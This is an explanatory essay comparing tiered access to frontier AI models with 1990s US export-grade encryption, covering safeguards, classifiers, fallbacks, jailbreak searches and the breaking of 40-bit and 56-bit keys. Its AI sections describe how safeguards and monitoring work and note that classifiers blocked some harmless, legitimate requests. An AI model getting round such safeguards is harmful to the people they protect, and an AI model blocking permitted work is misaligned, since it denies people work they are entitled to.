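# Public and Privileged Access to Frontier AI Models, and the Lessons of Export-Grade Cryptography

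## Access tiers for AI models and the strength of encryption

An access tier determines which AI models or capabilities a class of users can use, and on what conditions. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, now offer a public tier open to any customer and a privileged tier open only to approved users. They also keep some unreleased models for their own staff. The United States similarly graded encryption in the 1990s, when its rules let companies export only products with deliberately weakened keys.

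OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares model responses at different access tiers. The first request was for a working exploit, with documentation, for a publicly documented flaw in widely used web software. An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a flaw, and security teams can use one to check whether a repair has fixed it. The public version of GPT-5.5 produced either a notice that the system had flagged the chat for possible cybersecurity risk, or an answer that declined to supply the exploit and offered defensive aids such as a version scanner. For a vetted security professional, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit, a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, and the instructions. OpenAI then asked for an attack on a live machine. GPT-5.5 declined even for the vetted user, while GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for a smaller group of specialists,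 built the attack and used it to break into a test service.

Work of this kind is dual-use, meaning it can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. A criminal and a defender could send the same request, so a provider that looks only at the request has to refuse both or help both. Access tiers also give the provider information about who is asking.

### How a provider controls a model

A language model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model answers a request. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. The leading commercial models are hosted, which means the weights stay on the provider's computers and users only send requests and receive answers. Hosting makes fine-grained access tiers practical because the provider can treat two customers differently, watch how each behaves, and change the terms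 or cut off access the next day. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, so it can't control access in these ways.

Even when a model is hosted, a competitor can copy some of its abilities by collecting a large number of its answers and training another model on them, which is called distillation. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in June 2026 that it had found large-scale attempts to do this, and warned that the copies could reach the public without adequate safeguards.

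Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Some are built into the model, which learns during training to refuse certain tasks. Others operate outside it, such as classifiers, which are separate AI systems that inspect requests or answers and block those they rate as risky. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026) describes a current design that runs a detector over the model's internal activity on every request and passes on whatever the detector flags. Providers also monitor accounts over time, because an attacker can split a harmful project into requests that each look innocent. Anthropic keeps all traffic for its strongest models for 30 days, partly to catch such attacks.

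When a classifier blocks a request, the provider can refuse it or use a fallback, which passes the request to a less capable model. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026, used a fallback for most questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and told the user when it happened. Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions were affected and acknowledged that some of the blocked requests were harmless. The effect differs between users, since a biologist could meet the fallback on most working days while a novelist might never meet it.

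A jailbreak is a way to get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of requests and so defeat a safeguard almost entirely. They search for these before release. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in its GPT-5.6 models. Even so, Anthropic thinks complete prevention is probably impossible. It says it aims to make the remaining jailbreaks so slow and expensive that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

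### Ways to make a tier

The bluntest method is to withhold the model. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, and the public had no access to a model of that class until June. A developer can also release a model but hold back an ability. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic kept cybersecurity tasks out of the training of Claude Opus 5, a public model. Anthropic evidently did not think this was enough, because Opus 5 exchanges that look like cybersecurity risks still fall back to an older model. That caution seems right, since a model that is good at writing and debugging software will pick up much of what it takes to find flaws in it.

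Another approach gives everyone the same model and varies the safeguards around it. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable and Claude Mythos share one underlying model, with Fable open to all and Mythos open to organisations that apply. Tiers can then differ by as little as one setting. Approved users of OpenAI's security programme can turn on a setting that reduces refusals for a given request, which is off by default, according to OpenAI's help page.

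Removing a model's outer safeguards does not remove the refusals it learned in training, which for some work are the larger obstacle. OpenAI therefore trains separate, more permissive models. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as developing chains of exploits or bypassing a login. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them with every safeguard on and 2.0% with the outer screening removed. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%, so almost all of the difference came from training. The test draws on the most sensitive security work, so the half-point gain from removing the screening is a poor guide to everyday defence, where OpenAI says the screening does block legitimate tasks.

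A separately trained model may be more capable as well as more willing to comply, and the two are easy to confuse. In May, OpenAI described GPT-5.5-Cyber as mainly refusing less, with no large advantage in skill. Its successor in August had additional training in finding unknown flaws and building exploits, and OpenAI reported that it scored better than the general model on some tests and worse on others.

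Governments can restrict access by country. US export controls took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of service in June 2026. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the models returned on 1 July with a new classifier, which blocked in more than 99% of cases the jailbreak that had prompted the controls.

Price and contracts also separate users into tiers, usually without any judgement about danger. Providers charge by the token, which is a word or part of one. Anthropic set Fable 5.2's price at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and a mode that runs up to 2.5 times as fast costs twice as much. Contracts can add other conditions. For example, OpenAI requires approved security users to accept restrictions on what they do with the model and to make legal attestations. Most tiers combine several of these methods.

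### Secret keys and the cost of a search

Nobody can say in advance how much effort an attacker will need to jailbreak a model, whereas the effort needed to break encryption can be estimated. The weakening of encryption in the 1990s was specified in exact numbers.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In secret-key encryption the sender and the receiver use the same key, a string of bits (ones and zeros). The key length is the number of bits, and a key of k bits has 2^k possible values. If the scrambling method has no flaw to exploit, an eavesdropper can do no better than try the keys one after another until the message makes sense. The right key might turn up on the first attempt or the last, and on average the search ends about halfway through. At R keys a second, the average time in seconds is therefore:

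T = 2^(k−1) / R

A computer that tests one million keys a second can try all 2^40 possible 40-bit keys, about 1.1 trillion, in about 12.7 days. On average, it finds the right key in half that time. Each additional bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key, with 16 more bits, takes 65,536 times as long. At the same speed, the full search would take nearly 2,300 years.

| Key length | Number of keys | Average search at a million keys a second | Average search at a trillion keys a second |
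|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 6.4 days | about half a second |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | about 1,140 years | about 10 hours |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 5 × 10^24 years | about 5 × 10^18 years |

The last column matters because R increases over time. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine that cost $250,000. A machine of that speed could search the same fraction of all 40-bit keys in about three seconds. Each doubling of an attacker's speed in effect removes one bit from the key, so a length that looks adequate when a product ships can become too short while the product is still in use. The 128-bit keys now in common use cannot be found by search at any plausible speed. Even at a trillion keys a second, the average search would take hundreds of millions of times the present age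 of the universe.

### Public keys and why they are longer

With secret-key encryption, two strangers, such as a shopper and an online shop, first have to agree on a key without an eavesdropper learning it. Public-key encryption solves this problem with a pair of keys. The shop publishes one, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps the other private for decrypting. Because public-key operations are slow, web browsers have traditionally used them only at the start of a connection, to set up a shared secret key that then encrypts everything else. An attacker who breaks either part can read the traffic, so a long secret key gives no protection if the public key used to deliver it is weak.

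The best-known public-key method is RSA, which dates from 1977. Its public key contains a large number N, the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who recovers the primes can work out the private key. Multiplying two primes is easy, but recovering them from their product is hard, although a proposed answer is quick to check. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* gives the example of a 260-digit number that an engineer factored in September 2026. Given one of the primes, a single division confirms the result.

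Public keys need far more bits than secret keys because an attacker can break them without trying every possible value. For example, 3,233 is a 12-bit number, but finding that it is 53 times 61 does not require going through all 4,096 strings of 12 bits. One of the two factors must be smaller than the square root of 3,233, which is about 57, so it is enough to try the primes up to that point. For numbers of realistic size, mathematicians have much better methods, which collect many relations between smaller numbers and combine them until the factors appear. These methods exploit the arithmetic structure of the number being factored, and a well-designed secret-key cipher has no such structure to exploit.

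An RSA public key must be much longer than a secret key to be equally strong. *New RSA number factored*, a post on John D. Cook's website, estimates that an 862-bit RSA key, the size of that 260-digit number, is about as strong as a 74-bit secret key. A 2,048-bit RSA key, the minimum that current recommendations allow, is about as strong as a 107-bit secret key. Going from 862 to 2,048 bits multiplies an attacker's work by roughly ten billion, and each additional bit of strength requires about 36 more bits of public key.

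On this scale, a 512-bit key was already weak in the 1990s. In March 1999 Netscape, then a leading web browser, shipped with a 512-bit RSA key belonging to a certificate authority, an organisation whose signature tells a browser that a website is genuine. Researchers factored another 512-bit number later that year. McPherrin (2026), in *I’ve factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, broke the Netscape key in 32 hours on one desktop computer, recovering a private key that could vouch for any website to that old browser.

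Factoring also becomes easier as methods improve, not only as machines get faster. The 862-bit record lasted about two weeks before *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) reported the factors of an 896-bit number, found with the help of Anthropic's Claude. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November the agents found cheaper ways to attack 1,024-bit keys, but that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

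### Grading a capability by user

In the 1990s, US export rules typically limited exported products to 40-bit secret keys and 512-bit public keys, while American customers could buy much stronger encryption. AI developers now make a similar distinction between users when they decide how much help their models give with hacking and biology. Both cases raise the question of what happens when someone deliberately gives different users different levels of a capability.

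OpenAI presents its tiers as a way to release GPT-5.6 widely while reserving the most sensitive cyber and biological capabilities for trusted defenders. This assumes that the vetting works and that the public tier's safeguards hold. Tiers also give power to whoever runs the vetting, because they decide who gets the better tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that AI companies now help to choose which defenders can use the most advanced capabilities, in a field where advantage used to come largely from talent, data and infrastructure. A weakened version of a technology can also cause problems after the reasons for it have gone. The export limits on key length ended in 2000, but the weak encryption they had produced was still causing security failures in 2015 and 2016.

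## Export-grade encryption in web browsers in the 1990s

In 1954 the US government added encryption to the Munitions List, its register of weapons and military goods that need a State Department licence to export. Nearly all buyers of encryption then were armed forces and diplomats. In the 1960s banks began to want it for wiring money, and by the 1990s software companies wanted to build it into products they sold around the world. Encryption was still legally classified as a munition, and the classification covered any software that could keep information secret.

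The classification largely decided how hard an export licence was to get. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an expert committee's report, compared the Munitions List with the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. An item belonged on the Munitions List if it was "inherently military in character", whatever the buyer meant to do with it. The State Department had no deadline for deciding on a licence, could refuse on broad grounds of national interest, and did not have to defend its decision in court. The Commerce Department had 120 days, needed a specific reason to refuse, and had to consider whether foreign companies already sold something equivalent. Once a product moved to the Commerce list, its maker usually needed only a single government review to sell it to most countries. Software companies therefore wanted their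 products on the Commerce list.

None of this applied inside the United States, where Americans could legally buy and use encryption of any strength.

### What the government feared to lose

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised on the export licences. Its deputy director, McNamara (1999), told Congress in *Statement for the Record* that many of the world's communications were still unencrypted. Encryption had traditionally required cumbersome hardware, used by governments and armies. Once it was built into ordinary software, terrorists, drug traffickers and weapons proliferators who had never bothered with it would begin to use it. McNamara also stressed speed, citing the decoded Japanese naval messages that revealed the plan to invade Midway in 1942. Such intelligence is worthless if it arrives late. Even a breakable key can therefore harm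 an intelligence agency, because a day of computing is easy to justify for one important message but hard to justify for each of ten thousand routine ones.

The licensing process itself gave the NSA useful information. McNamara said that reviews showed the agency what companies were exporting, to whom and for what purpose. The National Research Council listed gathering this information as one of the two purposes of the controls, along with delaying the spread of strong encryption.

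The FBI worried that encryption would prevent police from reading what they seized under a warrant or intercepted through a wiretap. *Impact of Encryption on Law Enforcement and Public Safety* (Freeh, 1996), by the bureau's director, describes a drug case in which a suspect's telephone encryption device frustrated a court-ordered wiretap, and an espionage case in which Soviet handlers told the spy Aldrich Ames to encrypt the computer files he passed to them. Export rules could not stop a criminal in the United States from buying strong encryption, so Freeh preferred key escrow, in which someone stores a copy of each key so that the authorities can decrypt. He still opposed lifting export controls on products without key escrow, partly because several allied governments feared the widespread export of unbreakable American encryption.

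Critics replied that strong encryption was already available abroad and on the internet. The government's best answer was that most people use whatever comes with their software, even when stronger encryption is available elsewhere. Freeh argued that this would be true even of criminals, because they have to communicate with banks and other legitimate organisations. A National Research Council committee found considerable support for the government's answer. More than half of world sales in information technology came from the United States, and a government study had found no general-purpose software with encryption from a foreign manufacturer. The committee concluded that the controls had helped slow the use of encryption worldwide.

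It also pointed out that American export rules could not affect the ciphers that major powers designed for themselves. It added that few Americans used encryption either, although no law stopped them, so some of the delay abroad probably came from lack of interest. Senior intelligence officials accepted that their ability to intercept messages would decline in the long run. The case for the controls therefore depended on the value of a few more years of interception, and much of the evidence on that was secret. Thirteen of the committee's sixteen members had security clearances, and they concluded that the classified details were not essential to the argument on either side.

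### The 40-bit agreement of 1992

In 1992 the NSA and the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, agreed on a quick way to get software onto the Commerce list. Mass-market software qualified after a 7- or 15-day review if it encrypted data with 40-bit keys using RC2 or RC4, two ciphers from RSA Data Security. Any public key used to send the secret key could have at most 512 bits, and the software had to prevent users from changing either limit. To check a product, the State Department sent its maker test data and a random key. The maker encrypted the data and returned the result, which had to match the known answer.

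These conditions appeared in *Defense Trade News*, a State Department newsletter, and the department could change them without inviting public comment. The National Research Council could not find an analysis that explained the choice of 40 bits, and thought the number was most likely a political compromise. Many people outside government assumed that the NSA would approve only what it could easily break. The Council observed that people who reason this way can never accept an export limit, because they will take the approval of any key length as evidence that it is too short.

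Some buyers could get encryption stronger than 40 bits. Products intended only for banking or money transactions could use encryption of any strength, and American companies could usually get licences to use stronger products in their foreign offices. Software that only verified identities, without hiding the contents of messages, was largely exempt from the controls.

### One browser in two editions

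Netscape created the Secure Sockets Layer (SSL), the system that web browsers and sites used to encrypt credit card numbers and other private data. To comply with the export rules, Netscape made two editions of its browser. The US edition used 128-bit secret keys and RSA public keys, typically of 1,024 bits or more. The international edition was limited to 40-bit secret keys and 512-bit RSA keys.

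The 40-bit version was a deliberately weakened form of the 128-bit one. Adrian's *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* describes the export mode of early SSL as sending all but five of the key's 16 bytes unencrypted. The browser protected those five with the server's public key. An eavesdropper could copy the other 11 bytes, or 88 bits, and had only 2^40 possibilities left to try. Because the disclosed bits changed from one connection to the next, they still prevented an attacker from working through all the 40-bit keys once, storing the results in a table, and looking up every later connection there.

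The limit on public keys required a different method. A website could have a long RSA key to prove its identity, because the export rules were lenient about proof of identity, but an exported browser could not use that key to encrypt the connection's secret. In SSL 3.0, which appeared in 1996, the server sent a certificate containing its long key, followed by a 512-bit key signed with the long one. The browser checked the signature and then used the short key to encrypt the secret. The signature showed that the short key came from the site, but did not make it harder to factor.

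A connection could be only as strong as the weaker party's software allowed. An American shop with full-strength software still had a 40-bit connection to a customer in Paris who used the international edition.

Many Americans had 40-bit connections as well. They could legally use the strong edition, but its distributors had to keep it from foreigners, which was awkward on the internet. In a letter of March 1994, the State Department suggested two ways to post encryption software. The distributor could restrict connections to the United States and Canada, or keep the software in a directory whose name changed every few minutes and display the current name next to a notice that the software was for American and Canadian use only. Netscape at first sold its strong edition in a box and offered only the weak one for download. The National Research Council found that Americans used the downloadable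 edition much more widely because it was much easier to get. Netscape later offered the strong edition online too, but in 1999 the 128-bit download was still harder to reach on its website than the weak one. Most users, even in the United States, had the weak international edition.

Other companies made similar choices. Microsoft planned to ship version 4 of Windows NT worldwide with a 40-bit module, which American customers could replace with a stronger one, though the committee expected that many would not. Writing a second version of a program was fairly cheap, but a company then had to market, manufacture and support both. American technology companies also made about half their sales abroad, so a single weak product made more sense for many of them. The FBI told the committee that export controls "may well have slowed" the sale of encryption products within the United States, where no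 law restricted them.

### Strong encryption for approved websites

Banks had customers abroad whose browsers could manage only 40 bits. In the late 1990s Microsoft and Netscape solved this with Server-Gated Cryptography, which Netscape called International Step-Up. The exported browsers contained the strong ciphers but kept them switched off until they met a website with a special certificate. A connection went as follows:

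1. The browser opened the connection with a message that listed only its export-grade ciphers.
2. The server replied with its certificate. If it belonged to an approved organisation, the certificate contained a mark that allowed strong encryption.
3. The browser looked for the mark, and also checked that the certificate came from one of the few certificate authorities it accepted for this purpose.
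4. If the certificate passed, the browser negotiated again, this time offering 128-bit ciphers. Microsoft's browser sent a new opening message as soon as it had examined the certificate, whereas Netscape's set up the weak connection first and then renegotiated it.

Customers did not have to apply for or install anything. The website held the privileged access, so the same copy of a browser could use 128-bit encryption with a bank and 40-bit encryption with a bookshop.

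At first only financial organisations could get the certificates. The National Research Council thought it sensible to treat banks specially because the world's financial system needed good protection. McNamara also argued that banks are well regulated and have a good record of answering lawful requests for information. The government gave up little by letting banks use strong encryption, because investigators could ask them for the records. In 1999 online merchants, healthcare organisations and insurance companies also became eligible, and from January 2000 anyone could buy a certificate. Some certificate authorities continued to charge extra for them long after ordinary browsers had strong encryption without them.

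Under this system, every exported copy of the browser included full-strength ciphers. The only restriction on their use was a certificate check that ran on the foreign user's own computer.

### Breaking the 40-bit key

In July 1995 Hal Finney posted a recording of an encrypted order to Netscape's online shop, made with an invented name and address, and challenged internet users to decrypt it. Damien Doligez, a French researcher, announced the answer in *SSL challenge* that August. Doligez had used about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers at three French institutions, and had found the key in eight days after trying slightly more than half of the possibilities. The machines were otherwise idle, so the search cost almost nothing. Another group had found the key slightly earlier. According to Clayton, who surveyed several such searches, that group began in the wrong half of the range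 and tried more than 99.6% of the keys.

Doligez concluded that exportable SSL was meant to be easy for governments to break but too hard for amateurs, and that it failed to keep amateurs out. A mailing-list reply, *Re: SSL challenge* (1995), objected that nobody would tie up 120 workstations to steal one credit card number when there were hundreds of cheaper ways to get one. Netscape argued similarly, estimating that breaking one session took at least $10,000 of computing time. This was a reasonable defence in 1995, but it depended on the price of computing. In January 1996 Andrew Twyman, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, broke the same encryption in eight days on a single $83,000 graphics computer, at an estimated cost of $584.

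The same month, seven cryptographers and computer scientists worked out how much further the price of breaking a key could fall. In *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) calculated how long attackers with different budgets would need, using either off-the-shelf programmable chips or custom chips.

| Attacker's equipment | Average time for a 40-bit key | Average time for a 56-bit key |
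|---|---|---|
| $10,000 of programmable chips | 12 minutes | a year and a half |
| $300,000 of programmable chips | 24 seconds | 19 days |
| $300,000 of custom chips | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours |
| $10 million of custom chips | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes |

A single programmable chip on a $400 card could find a 40-bit key in about five hours. If it ran continuously for three years, each key would cost eight cents. At that price, breaking keys to steal credit card numbers was well worthwhile for an attacker with plenty of traffic to decrypt.

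### The recommended key lengths

Blaze and colleagues recommended secret keys of at least 75 bits for data that needed protection immediately. Even with $300 million worth of equipment, an attacker would need about 70 days to break each 75-bit key, at a cost of about $19 million. For new systems they recommended at least 90 bits, because they assumed that computing power at a given price would double every 18 months, making a key about 14 bits weaker over 20 years. They also argued that there was rarely any practical reason to offer different strengths, since encrypting with a 128-bit key takes hardly more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit one. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, had hired them, according to IEEE's *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security* (1996). The group's members stood to gain from looser export rules, though the calculations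 were simple enough for anyone to check.

The National Research Council recommended a much smaller change. It wanted the government to relax the controls step by step, starting by making it easy to export products that used the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard (DES), the government's standard cipher for unclassified data since 1977. Companies could also use public keys of about 1,024 bits, but would have to give the government their technical specifications, including the source code if necessary. The committee knew that a very well-funded organisation could break DES by trying every key, but thought DES would remain good enough for most purposes for another decade because only such organisations could mount the attack.

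A 75-bit key takes an attacker roughly half a million times as much work to break as a 56-bit key. The two groups chose such different key lengths because Blaze and colleagues were trying to keep out intelligence agencies, while the National Research Council was willing to leave them some access. The Council reasoned that if foreign customers could not buy DES from American companies, they might turn to foreign products with even stronger encryption, which would be worse for American intelligence.

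In January 1997 RSA Data Security offered $1,000 to anyone who could break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key. Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke it in just under three and a half hours and announced the result in *Last nail for US crypto export policy?* (Goldberg, 1997). He used about 250 idle university workstations, which together tried 100 billion keys an hour and found the right one after searching about a third of the possibilities.

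William Crowell, McNamara's predecessor at the NSA, drew the opposite lesson from Goldberg's result. In his testimony that March, *Prepared Statement of William P. Crowell* (1997), he calculated that the same workstations would need 41 years on average to find a 56-bit key and 13 trillion times the age of the universe to find a 128-bit one. He concluded that the police could not rely on trying every key and needed another way to decrypt. He was right about 128-bit keys. His arithmetic for 56-bit keys was also correct, but it assumed that an attacker would use office computers.

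Sixteen months later, the Electronic Frontier Foundation broke a DES key with a purpose-built machine that cost $250,000. According to Microsoft's *Symmetric Key Length*, the machine tried 92 billion keys a second and found the key after trying about a quarter of the possibilities. The search took 56 hours, and in January 1999 an improved version needed about 22. At 92 billion keys a second, an average search takes about four and a half days, much longer than the three hours that Blaze and colleagues had estimated for a slightly larger budget. They had counted mainly the cost of the chips, and the National Research Council had rightly warned that designing and running such a machine usually costs more than the hardware. Even so, the Council's committee had expected DES to remain good enough for a decade, and a non-profit group broke it in two years.

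### The end of the key-length limits

President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce list by executive order in November 1996. Companies could also export 56-bit products if they promised to add key recovery by the end of 1998. Key recovery was a version of key escrow in which private organisations, rather than the government, would hold the means to decrypt and give it to officials with legal authority. The Independent's *Security fears give hackers an easy ride in US* reported early in 1997 that most computer companies had rejected this demand. Crowell was more hopeful and cited a key recovery alliance, formed by IBM, that more than 50 companies had joined, though it was still some way from offering a product that customers wanted to buy.

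In September 1997, FBI director Louis Freeh asked Congress to require key recovery even in products sold within the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Encryption Debate*. The Clinton administration did not adopt the idea. By 1999 it had dropped the key recovery requirement for exported 56-bit products and allowed those products to use 1,024-bit RSA keys. SSL gained a new set of export ciphers at this strength, although the Electronic Frontier Foundation had already shown that a 56-bit key could not withstand a determined attacker.

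Congress was considering a bill that would have freed most encryption software from export controls. McNamara opposed it in July 1999, chiefly because the NSA would lose the reviews and the power to refuse a licence. Six months later, in January 2000, the administration dropped the limits on key length but kept the reviews. Under the Commerce Department's new rules, a company could export retail products with keys of any length after a one-time review, and published source code had its own exemption. Exports to embargoed countries remained banned. The software industry had complained for years that weak encryption was costing it sales and holding back online shopping, and free programs such as PGP and court challenges had added to the pressure.

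That February, Freeh told a Senate subcommittee that the FBI had been unable to decrypt files in 53 cases the previous year, as The Register's *Crypto must be controlled* (2000) reported. The key-length limits were still in force when these cases arose, but they could have done little to prevent most of them, because suspects in the United States had always been free to buy strong encryption.

Browser makers soon stopped producing separate export editions. But TLS 1.0, the standard that succeeded SSL in 1999, still included the export ciphers. Adrian notes that the conventional advice to website operators was to leave every cipher switched on so older browsers could still connect.

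## How strong encryption spread despite the export rules

While exported American browsers were limited to 40-bit keys, anyone with an internet connection could download much stronger encryption for free. The best-known example was Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program that Philip Zimmermann, a software consultant in Colorado, released in 1991. A Senate bill that year included a non-binding resolution in favour of trap doors, which would let the government read anyone's encrypted messages. In a court declaration that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) has put online, Zimmermann said he wanted Americans to have strong encryption before it became illegal, and gave PGP away so that it would spread widely.

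PGP's keys were far longer than the export rules allowed. Reason's *Technology* (1994) reports that someone put the program on the internet after Zimmermann released it, and that it soon reached London and Moscow. Customs agents questioned Zimmermann about its export in February 1993, and a federal grand jury in San Jose then investigated. Prosecutors subpoenaed his email records, and he could communicate with his former collaborators abroad only through their lawyers. According to the Internet Hall of Fame, the investigation lasted three years and the publicity made PGP more popular. The government dropped the case in early 1996 without explanation.

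### Exporting a program as a book

Source code is the human-readable text of a program, which a computer has to translate before it can run. In March 1995 MIT Press published all of PGP's source code as a $55 book, in a typeface that scanners could read easily. Zimmermann (1995), in *Author's preface to the book*, presented its "mainly boring source code" as a matter of civil liberties.

The foreword warned that exporting the book might be illegal, because the State Department had not yet ruled on it. Hortmann (1995), in *new source of PGP sourcecode*, reported from the University of Bremen that international book distributors ignored the warning, and described how to reconstruct PGP by scanning the pages. The government never challenged the publisher. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, suggest that the book helps explain why the case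 against Zimmermann ended, but this is a guess based mostly on timing. Prosecutors may also have doubted that they could hold him responsible for an export someone else had made.

When the Commerce Department took over the controls in 1996, its rules exempted printed source code, although the department reserved the right to restrict print that was easy to scan. Zimmermann's company relied on the exemption. A notice for PGP 5.0, which the OpenBSD Handbook reproduces, cites the rule and explains that the company had published the code in books so that others could review it.

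The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* reports that the books went on sale in June 1997, before the program was released, and that activists took all 12 volumes, about 6,000 pages, to Norway to scan. Scanners make mistakes, and a single wrong character can stop a program from working. In a mailing-list message, *Re: New PGP signatures*, an activist called Lucky Green asked for volunteers outside the United States to proofread 100 pages each, using an error-correcting code for every page. PGPi, an archive at the University of Oslo, distributed the international versions of PGP, and sites in at least 16 other countries held copies.

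hoffmang9, in *The History of Code is Free Speech*, recalls secretly packing a set of the books for Lucky Green to send abroad by courier. A few days later the Commerce Department telephoned, and a colleague had to explain the export to officials in person.

Printing and scanning a program was laborious, but once someone had done it for a given version, anyone could download the result. Will Price, who worked on PGP at its later owner, Network Associates, wrote that printing more than 7,000 pages was trivial for a normal company, but that a one-person business would be unlikely to attempt it.

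### Karn's book and disk

Philip Karn, an engineer, tested how the export rules treated code on paper and on disk. In February 1994 he asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that included the source code of several ciphers. The department replied that the book was outside its jurisdiction. Karn then asked about a disk containing the same code, and the department classified it as a munition. He appealed twice within the department, lost both times, and sued.

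In *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, Judge Richey (1996) ruled for the government. He held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the State Department put on the Munitions List. He assumed that the constitutional right to free speech covered the code on the disk, but found that the government was restricting the code because of what it could do on a computer, regardless of the ideas it expressed. Such a restriction has to serve an important public interest and go no further than necessary. Karn argued that this one served no such interest because the same code was already available abroad, but the judge refused to second-guess the president on foreign policy.

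Richey also thought it rational to treat the two formats differently. Karn himself admitted that scanning the book or typing in the code abroad took more time and effort than using the disk. This is a reasonable defence of a rule meant to slow exports, but a much weaker defence of one meant to stop them, as the volunteers in Norway showed the following year. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997 because the Commerce Department had by then taken over the controls.

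### Foreign substitutes

American law could not stop foreigners from writing their own encryption software. In Australia, Eric Young and Tim Hudson wrote SSLeay, a free version of the SSL system with full-strength ciphers, which let website operators anywhere add strong encryption without importing American code. Its successor, OpenSSL, became one of the most widely used encryption libraries in the world. Customers with exported browsers still got weak encryption, even if the server supported strong encryption. Another Australian program, Fortify, fixed this by altering the exported copy of Netscape's browser on a user's computer so that it could use 128-bit encryption with any website that supported it.

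Some companies built businesses on the weak encryption in exported browsers. Baltimore Technologies, which had its regional headquarters in Dublin, sold a product that sent a browser's web traffic through separate Java programs with 128-bit encryption. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. A US government advisory committee reported that by 1998 Brokat had 250 employees and half of the European market for internet banking software, and that encryption itself brought in a tenth or less of its revenue. The controls had therefore cost American companies sales of banking software as well as encryption.

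The fullest count of foreign products is in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a survey by George Washington University and Network Associates.

| | December 1997 | May 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign encryption products | 656 | 805 |
| Countries producing them | 29 | 35 |
| Products from the United Kingdom | 119 | 139 |
| Products from Germany | 76 | 104 |

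At least 167 of the 805 products used ciphers stronger than 56-bit DES. The researchers bought or downloaded many foreign products over the years and judged their average quality comparable to that of American ones. They also found foreign companies claiming in advertisements that American encryption involved red tape and might be weak.

The survey shows that strong encryption was for sale in many countries, but it counts products without measuring how many people used each one. Only about a fifth of the products definitely had strong ciphers. Some of the apparent growth came from better searching, since the researchers concentrated on finding products missing from the earlier list. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that campaigned against the controls, helped pay for the work, and Network Associates sold PGP. Both organisations wanted Congress to conclude that foreign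 competitors were catching up, though their interest in the result doesn't make the counts wrong.

### Source code as speech

Daniel Bernstein challenged the controls in court. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he invented an encryption method called Snuffle, partly to make a political point. The rules restricted encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn a message into a short fingerprint from which nobody can recover the message. Snuffle showed how to turn such a function into an encryption system. Bernstein wanted to publish an academic paper about Snuffle, instructions in English, and the source code, which filled fewer than four printed pages. The State Department told him he needed a licence for all three. He sued in February 1995, and that June the department conceded that he could publish the paper.

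His central argument was that source code is speech, because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and courts are especially suspicious of rules that require a licence before publication, which lawyers call prior restraints. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel agreed in 1996 that source code was speech. She then held that the State Department's rules were unconstitutional. In 1997 she held that the Commerce Department's rules were too, but her order did not take effect while the government appealed.

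In May 1999 an appeals panel upheld her decision by two votes to one. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, Fletcher (1999) compared source code to mathematicians' equations and economists' graphs. The government had argued that code was different because it could control a computer. Fletcher replied that speech does not lose its protection just because it does something useful. Under the export rules, officials could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, a standard that hardly limited them in practice. They had 90 days to decide, but could avoid the deadline by referring an application to the president, and no court could review a refusal. Fletcher stressed that the ruling was narrow. It did not hold that all software is speech, or decide whether the government could restrict encryption under a licensing system with proper limits.

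The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, thought source code was mainly a tool for building an encryption machine. In his view, most people who obtain it want to keep their messages secret, not to discuss how it works. He accepted that academics such as Bernstein also use code to communicate. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules violated his own rights, but would not have struck them down for everyone.

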